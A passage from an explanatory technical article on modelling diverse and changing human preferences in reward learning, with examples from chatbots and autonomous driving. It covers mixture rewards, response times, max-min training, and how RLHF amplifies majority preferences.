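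Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons alone, even in unlimited numbers, are not enough to recover the rewards of unseen people. But their proof covers only the simplified network. Ordinary logistic regression would recover a linear Bradley-Terry reward from enough varied comparisons, so the comparisons contain the necessary information and the fixed matrix loses it.

Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose. In a standard model of decisions, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap, plus noise, until it reaches a threshold. If $\bar z$ is the average choice and $\bar t$ the average time for the same question, the gap is

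$$g = \frac{\bar z}{2 \bar t}$$

This removes the distortion, because strong preferences lead to fast choices. However, the formula needs averages, which the analysis obtains from many people who share the same reward and answer the same question. A chatbot with one new user doesn't have that data.

In simulations, using response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69.4% to 87.5% on people unlike those in training. With real choices between foods, accuracy for unseen people rose from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model had 16 of their earlier choices. None of these tests involved chatbot replies.

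Evidence from chatbots is a reason for caution. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models that read a user's earlier comparisons as part of the prompt. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in that history, so that it described a user with the opposite preferences, left about 86% of previously correct predictions unchanged. The models did use the history, which on one dataset raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user had asked.

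In their alternative, each earlier comparison changes some of the network's weights directly:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top$$

where $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the network's summaries of the chosen and rejected replies, $v$ is linked to the direction that raises the reward, and $\eta$ is the step size. Reversing every label reverses the total change exactly. With this method, accuracy on the same dataset rose to 75.4%.

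### A user who switches

Suppose the same student is taking the nutrition class and entering the business competition, and needs a different essay for each. The three approaches depend on different information, so they fail in different ways.

| | What it needs | When it fails to follow the switch |
|---|---|---|
| MoPLEx | Rankings that reveal the mode | The student has not ranked anything since the switch |
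| MiCRo | A prompt or context that reveals the mode | The student doesn't mention the purpose |
| In-context adaptation | Several comparisons from one person in one mode | The earlier comparisons come from both modes |

MoPLEx can learn both rewards from this student because it doesn't assume that a person keeps the same mode. But when a new prompt arrives, it has only the mixing weights for choosing between the rewards. MiCRo switches between them easily if the student names the class or the competition. Otherwise the request looks the same both times, so MiCRo assigns the same weights.

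In-context adaptation has more trouble. In the left-turn example, suppose the driver is aggressive half the time and timid half the time, and the features are speed and whether the cars crash. In the average that the simplified network uses, the choices of A over T cancel those of T over A, while the choices against C all count in the same direction. The program therefore ranks the crash last and ties the two safe turns. This is the pooled reward again, but for a single person. The weight changes in Wang and colleagues' method also add up, so opposite choices between the same two essays cancel.

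Response times could help, but not in the formula above. With a gap of 2 in either mood, the driver takes 0.19 units of time on average, while an indifferent driver takes 0.25. But the formula divides the average choice by the time, and the average choice is zero for both drivers, so it gives both a gap of zero.

If a mode lasts for a whole session, a system can estimate it afresh each session. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, learn a mixture from earlier users' sessions, then start with it for each new user and update it from that user's choices. For each question, the system shows two replies in different styles. On students and topics not used in development, the method removed 44 to 48% of the excess regret of randomly chosen pairs, where regret measures how far the two replies fall short of the user's best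 option. Treating a returning user as new would prevent the mode from an earlier session from affecting the current estimate.

To handle a switch in the middle of a session, the program could use only the most recent comparisons, but it would then have little to learn from. In the food study, accuracy for unseen people fell from 70.5% with 16 earlier choices to 60.5% with four.

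## Choosing how to act when there are several rewards

Even if a program has recovered both drivers' rewards and their mixing weights exactly, the car can make only one turn at the junction, so it needs a rule for choosing between A and T.

### Averaging rewards and averaging actions

An obvious rule is to average the modes' rewards using the mixing weights. The aggressive mode gives A, T and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the timid mode gives them 0, 2 and −2. With equal weights, the averages are 1, 1 and −2. This is again a single reward that ties the two safe turns, as the pooled reward does. If the aggressive mode's weight is 60%, the averages are 1.2, 0.8 and −2, and the car makes the aggressive turn for everybody.

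Recovering both rewards is still useful because a program can then calculate the averages directly. The pooled reward depends on win rates and may rank behaviours differently from the averages.

However, the average depends on the units of each reward, and comparisons measure rewards by how consistently people choose. If the timid drivers' rewards were 0, 4 and −4, they would have the same ranking as before but make fewer mistakes. With a 40% share, they would raise T's average to 1.6, above A's 1.2, so the car would brake for everybody. The comparisons can't show whether these drivers care more about their turn or just answer more carefully. Rescaling every reward to between 0 and 1 would remove the advantage of careful answers, but it would also remove real differences in how much people care.

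Averaging the rewards at least never leads to the accident. If every mode ranks C last, C also has the lowest average. Averaging the actions is another matter:

$$\arg\max_x \sum_m \alpha_m R_m(x) \quad \text{is not the same as} \quad \sum_m \alpha_m \arg\max_x R_m(x)$$

The left side is the behaviour with the highest average reward. The right side is the average of the behaviours that score highest under each mode. With T at a speed of −1, A at +1 and equal shares, the right side is 0, the speed of the crash.

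Imitation learning can accidentally train a car to average its drivers' actions. Suppose half of the recorded drivers accelerate fully, represented by +1, and the other half brake hard, represented by −1. The average squared error is 1 if the network outputs 0, and 2 if it outputs either +1 or −1. A network trained to minimise this error therefore learns to hold the car's speed, even though no driver did so.

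Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also object that behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, captures only average driving. Generative models avoid this problem by learning the whole distribution of recorded behaviours and drawing one from it. But common behaviours dominate the distribution, so a rare style may appear only after many draws.

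### Committing to one mode

A car that picks a mode at random avoids the average as long as it keeps that mode for the whole manoeuvre. Suppose it instead picks again ten times a second, accelerating fully in one mode and braking hard in the other. Over three seconds it makes 30 picks, and in 99.5% of attempts its average acceleration is less than half of full strength in either direction, so it is likely to end up close to C.

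A car that commits to one mode can still adjust its actions along the way. The aggressive reward ranks the crash last too, so a car that follows it can brake if the oncoming car turns out to be too fast. But the car must not switch rewards halfway across the junction, when it may be too late to carry out the other turn.

Cao and colleagues, whose study supplied the left-turn example, built a two-level system on this idea. The lower level has a separate policy for each driving mode, trained by imitation, so no policy has to copy a mixture of aggressive and timid driving. At the upper level, a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the mode and can switch modes as the traffic changes.

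The division makes both kinds of learning easier. Neither can cover every situation alone. Reinforcement learning now only has to choose among a few ready-made ways of driving. In experiments and user studies, Cao and colleagues found the combination safer and more efficient than the methods they compared it with.

Bıyık notes that the system needs driving data already labelled by mode. A mixture of rewards learned from unlabelled rankings could replace those labels, because a planner can turn each recovered reward into a separate policy, and an upper level could then choose among them.

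This system chooses its mode based on the traffic, though, and at the junction both turns are safe. When the car cannot choose between A and T on safety and efficiency alone, it needs information about its passenger.

### Inferring the current mode

A few recent answers can reveal a lot. Suppose both modes are equally likely at first, and a passenger then chooses A over T $k$ times and T over A $l$ times without changing mode. With a reward gap of 2 in each mode, Bayes' rule gives

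$$P(\text{aggressive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(k-l)}}$$

One choice of A raises the probability from 50% to 88%, and two choices raise it to 98%. One choice of each brings it back to 50%.

The car can then average the rewards using these probabilities instead of the mixing weights. Averaging is therefore a reasonable rule, given the right weights. MiCRo does something similar for chatbots by making its weights depend on the prompt.

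Expected reward does not rise steadily with each extra answer, despite the jump to 98%. If the car makes the turn that its evidence favours, a passenger's expected reward is 1 with no answers and 1.76 with one. It is still 1.76 with two, because the second answer either agrees with the first, which doesn't change the turn, or contradicts it, so the evidence is balanced and the car has to guess. A designer who can ask only two questions about A and T therefore gains no expected reward from the second. A third answer raises the figure to 1.92.

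When a moderate turn is safe, the car also has to decide how sure it must be that the passenger is aggressive before it chooses A. In the earlier example, the moderate turn gives every passenger a reward of 1, while A gives aggressive passengers 3 and timid ones −3. A therefore has a higher expected reward than the moderate turn only if the probability that the passenger is aggressive is above two thirds.

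Old answers become less reliable if moods change. If there is a 20% chance that the passenger has switched since answering, a 98% probability that the passenger is in a particular mood falls to 79%. A model of changing moods, such as the one by Basu and colleagues, can estimate the chance of a switch, but it has to learn that from answers too.

Passengers may also not want to answer questions at a junction, so the car could infer some of the answers from their behaviour. Li and colleagues treat a human driver's takeover from the automatic system as a sign that the system was, for example, too aggressive or too conservative. They use these signs to collect training data, but a car could also use them to update its estimate of the passenger's mode.

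### Letting the passenger set the style

Passengers who know how they want the car to drive can specify their preferences directly, so these don't have to be inferred. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) train a single policy that takes as input the camera image, the car's movements and four style weights, for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. A separate core reward, which the passenger can't reduce, covers collisions, staying in lane and following the route.

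The program picks the style weights at random at the start of each training episode. The policy therefore learns to drive under many settings, and a passenger can change the setting during a trip without retraining. The part of the program that predicts future reward keeps a separate prediction for each objective, so it can learn about comfort and speed independently before combining them using the weights.

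The settings work as intended in CARLA, a driving simulator. On a right turn at a T-junction, the car averaged about 2 metres per second with all the weight on comfort, and reached 4.1 with all the weight on speed. Sideways acceleration was 0.9 metres per second squared in the comfort setting and peaked at 4.2 in the aggressive one. Over 480 test drives, raising the weight on aggressiveness increased acceleration and jerk, and raising the weight on comfort reduced speed and jerk. All these changes were statistically significant.

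The cars drove poorly. They completed 57% of their routes on average, and their driving score, which also deducts for collisions and other errors, was 42 out of 100. They ignored traffic lights, which the researchers had left out of the task. So the study shows that a passenger can steer a policy's driving style, but it hasn't yet shown this for a policy that drives competently.

Surmann and colleagues wanted smooth transitions between styles, but at the left turn a smooth transition is hazardous. If the speed changes continuously from T to A as the passenger moves a slider, some position in between produces C. The core reward penalises the crash, so the best policy would jump from one safe turn to the other, but a neural network may turn the jump into a gradual change. The reported collision rates are averages over all settings, so they would not reveal a dangerous setting in the middle.

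Another difficulty is that passengers think about being late or tired, not about weights. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets them give instructions in ordinary language. The system combines each instruction with a profile of the driver's lasting habits. It learned the profiles from 30 people who filled in a questionnaire about their driving and then drove through 20 scenarios in CARLA. One network summarises the questionnaire, another summarises the driving, and training makes the two summaries for the same person more similar. The system can then estimate a new driver's style from the questionnaire alone.

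GPT-5 proposed how much safety, efficiency and comfort should count for each instruction in each situation, and experts checked the proposals. An aggressive instruction also lets the car come closer to a collision before the safety reward drops. The researchers then trained the policy with these different rewards.

On a public driving benchmark, the efficiency score was 18.8% higher after aggressive instructions than after conservative ones. When every instruction used the same three reward weights, the difference was only 2.6%, so changing the weights accounts for most of the effect. But the car completed fewer routes successfully under aggressive instructions (67.4%) than under conservative ones (71.6%).

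The profile strongly influences how the car drives even when combined with an instruction, which may limit the combination's use for a timid driver in a hurry. In the emergency-braking scenarios, an aggressive instruction raised the average speed of one cautious driver's car from 4.6 to 5.0 metres per second, while a more aggressive driver's car averaged 8.1 without any instruction. If hurrying turns a timid driver into an aggressive one, this increase is too small.

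Wang and colleagues also compared their profiles with the style weights of Surmann and colleagues. For each of four drivers, they tested whether a classifier would place the car's driving in the same group as the driver's own. With the profiles, it did so in about 11 of 12 test runs for the two drivers whose data they had used in training, and in 10 of 12 for the two new drivers. With the style weights, it did so in 3 to 7 of 12. Ten people also rated the similarity, giving the profiles 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10 and the style weights 3.5 to 6.2.

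This is a harsh test of style weights because the researchers calculated them from each driver's records, whereas a real passenger could move the sliders until the ride felt right. Matching the driver's own style may also be the wrong goal. Basu and colleagues found that passengers generally preferred a more defensive style than their own, so a car that copies its owner perfectly could still drive too aggressively for them.

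### Protecting the worst-served group

Sometimes one policy has to serve everybody and nobody can say who is in the car. Maximising the average reward then gives the majority its favourite turn every time. Max-min training instead chooses the policy $\pi$ that gives the worst-served group $u$ as much as possible:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[R_u(x)\right]$$

For language models, developers subtract the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

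If the car picks A with probability $q$ and T otherwise, aggressive passengers have an expected reward of $2q$ and timid ones $2(1-q)$. The smaller of the two is highest when $q$ is one half. The size of the groups plays no role. With 60% aggressive passengers, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Aggressive passenger | Timid passenger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
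| Random mode, by mixing weight | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.04 |
| Max-min | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow one recent answer | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Passenger sets the style | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Max-min lowers the average passenger's reward by 0.2 and raises the timid passenger's from 0 to 1. Using a single recent answer works much better for both groups, so max-min is best kept for cases where the system can't learn who it is serving.

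Max-min training also has a weakness that averaging doesn't share. Comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards, so the timid group's rewards could just as well be 10, 12 and 8. Its rewards would then be high whatever the car did, and max-min training would always pick A. The designer has to give the groups a common zero, for instance by measuring how far each group's reward falls below the reward for its favourite behaviour.

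A small group causes a further problem, because max-min training may depend on the reward that the program has the least data on. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) study this problem in MaxMin-RLHF, a language model method by Chakraborty and colleagues that learns a separate reward for each group. The bound on the error in a group's reward shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If a group contributes 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the bound is about ten times as wide as it would be if all 10,000 came from that group.

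Their remedy uses what the groups have in common. It writes the weights of each group's reward as

$$\theta_u = B w_u$$

The program learns the columns of $B$, which are a few shared traits, from everybody's answers. Only $w_u$, the mix of traits, is specific to the group. At the junction, the answers of aggressive drivers would help the program learn how much timid drivers dislike a crash.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with simulated groups. In one task, a small language model continued film reviews. The majority wanted short texts, and the minority wanted positive texts and, to a lesser extent, short ones. In the other, a model solved school mathematics problems. The majority mostly wanted brief solutions and the minority mostly wanted detailed ones, though both gave some weight to a correct answer. The table gives the minority's average score.

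| Task | Minority share | Separate rewards | Shared traits | True rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.808 |
| Reviews | 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.808 |
| Mathematics | 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.415 |
| Mathematics | 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.415 |
| Mathematics | 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.415 |
| Mathematics | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.415 |

Sharing traits helped when the minority was small. In the mathematics task, it made results worse once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the group then had enough data to learn its own reward and the shared traits interfered. With separate rewards, the mathematics minority scored lower at 5% than at 1% despite having more data, so differences between individual rows are not very reliable.

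In the experiments, the program received each person's group as input. Like other methods that sort by person, these two don't suit a driver whose mood changes.

### How training exaggerates a majority

A planner that maximises a reward learned from a 60% majority for A chooses A every time, although the mixing weights might suggest it would do so about 60% of the time. In language models, the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps some randomness, so they choose A between 60% and 100% of the time, usually much closer to 100%.

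Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out how close. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the starting model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If a share $p$ of people prefer A to T, the Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap with $e^{r(A)-r(T)} = p/(1-p)$. Substituting this into the policy gives

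$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(T)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(T)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is Proposition 3.1 from Slocum and colleagues, written as odds. With $p = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that picks both equally often, the odds are $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ to 1, so the policy picks A 98% of the time. In their example, an 80% majority becomes 99.9999%. They report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1.

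| Share that prefers A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 53% | 77% | more than 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | more than 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | more than 99.99% | more than 99.99% |

The first row is the most worrying because such a small majority can easily arise by chance. These are the optimal policies, and real training may stop before reaching them.

Experiments show this narrowing. Slocum and colleagues trained a model with direct preference optimisation, and when it wrote stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept giving the doctor the same name. Preferences over names are presumably weak, but training amplifies even weak preferences.

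A similar narrowing occurs in driving. TrajHF, a system by Li and colleagues, starts with a model that generates many paths for a car and tunes it towards an aggressive style using 3,835 clips of human driving. The model generates eight paths for each clip. Paths closer to the human driver's receive a higher reward, and training makes the higher-reward paths more likely.

Five professional annotators compared the tuned and untuned models on 199 clips. They judged the tuned model's path at least as aggressive as required, relative to the untuned one, 75% of the time. Ordinary supervised tuning on the same clips reached 65%. Both figures overstate the benefit of tuning, because ties count as successes and the researchers had picked clips on which the untuned model strayed from the intended style.

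Reinforcement learning lowered a measure of the variety of the proposed paths from 0.36 to 0.26, while supervised tuning raised it to 0.39. Tuning towards one style is meant to reduce variety somewhat. But a much stronger penalty for abandoning the original model's behaviour kept variety at 0.36, and the average distance from the human path rose only slightly, from 1.12 to 1.18. A car tuned this way still has one style, so a timid passenger would need another model.

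### Keeping both behaviours

To keep minority behaviours in the output, Slocum and colleagues split the usual penalty into its two parts. One part rewards variety, with weight $\alpha$, and the other keeps the output plausible under the starting model, with weight $\beta$. The best policy becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$$

In ordinary training, the two weights are equal. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the starting model favours neither behaviour, the behaviour preferred by a 60% majority makes up 60% of the output.

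Developers can already add variety more simply by raising the "temperature" at which the model picks each word. Like the car that picks a mode ten times a second, this adds a little randomness at every step, and the errors accumulate. At a temperature of 1.4, the doctor stories contained strings that were not words. The new method changes the probabilities of whole texts but keeps their ranking, so the best text remains the most likely. Its stories were more varied, with much less damage to the language.

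Matching the population exactly was a poor target. Slocum and colleagues found that quality began to fall at high settings of $\alpha$, and they got the best results somewhere between ordinary training and exact proportions. They suggest noise in the data is one reason. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and much of this was probably random error, which a proportional policy would reproduce.

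At the junction, that error is the crash, C. When aggressive and timid drivers are equally common, the pooled reward puts C about 2.6 below each safe turn. With $\alpha = 1$ and a uniform starting model, the car would choose A and T 48% of the time each, and C almost 4% of the time. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.5 reduces the share of crashes to 0.3%, but it also raises a 60% majority between A and T to 69%. Lowering $\alpha$ has both effects because a single reward doesn't distinguish a real disagreement from a slip.

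With separate rewards, the car can keep both safe turns and almost never crash. It first picks a mode according to its mixing weight, then follows that mode's reward with a small $\beta$. The aggressive mode's reward for C is 4 lower than for A, so with a $\beta$ of 0.1 the odds against the crash are $e^{40}$ to 1. The same holds for the timid mode and T. The two safe turns occur in their proper shares, but an individual passenger still gets the turn they prefer only by chance.

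A chatbot, unlike a car, can produce both behaviours at once. If the student who asked about pineapple on pizza hasn't mentioned a purpose, the chatbot can write one essay for the nutrition class and another for the business competition. The student has more to read but picks the right one, and that choice is new evidence of the current mode.
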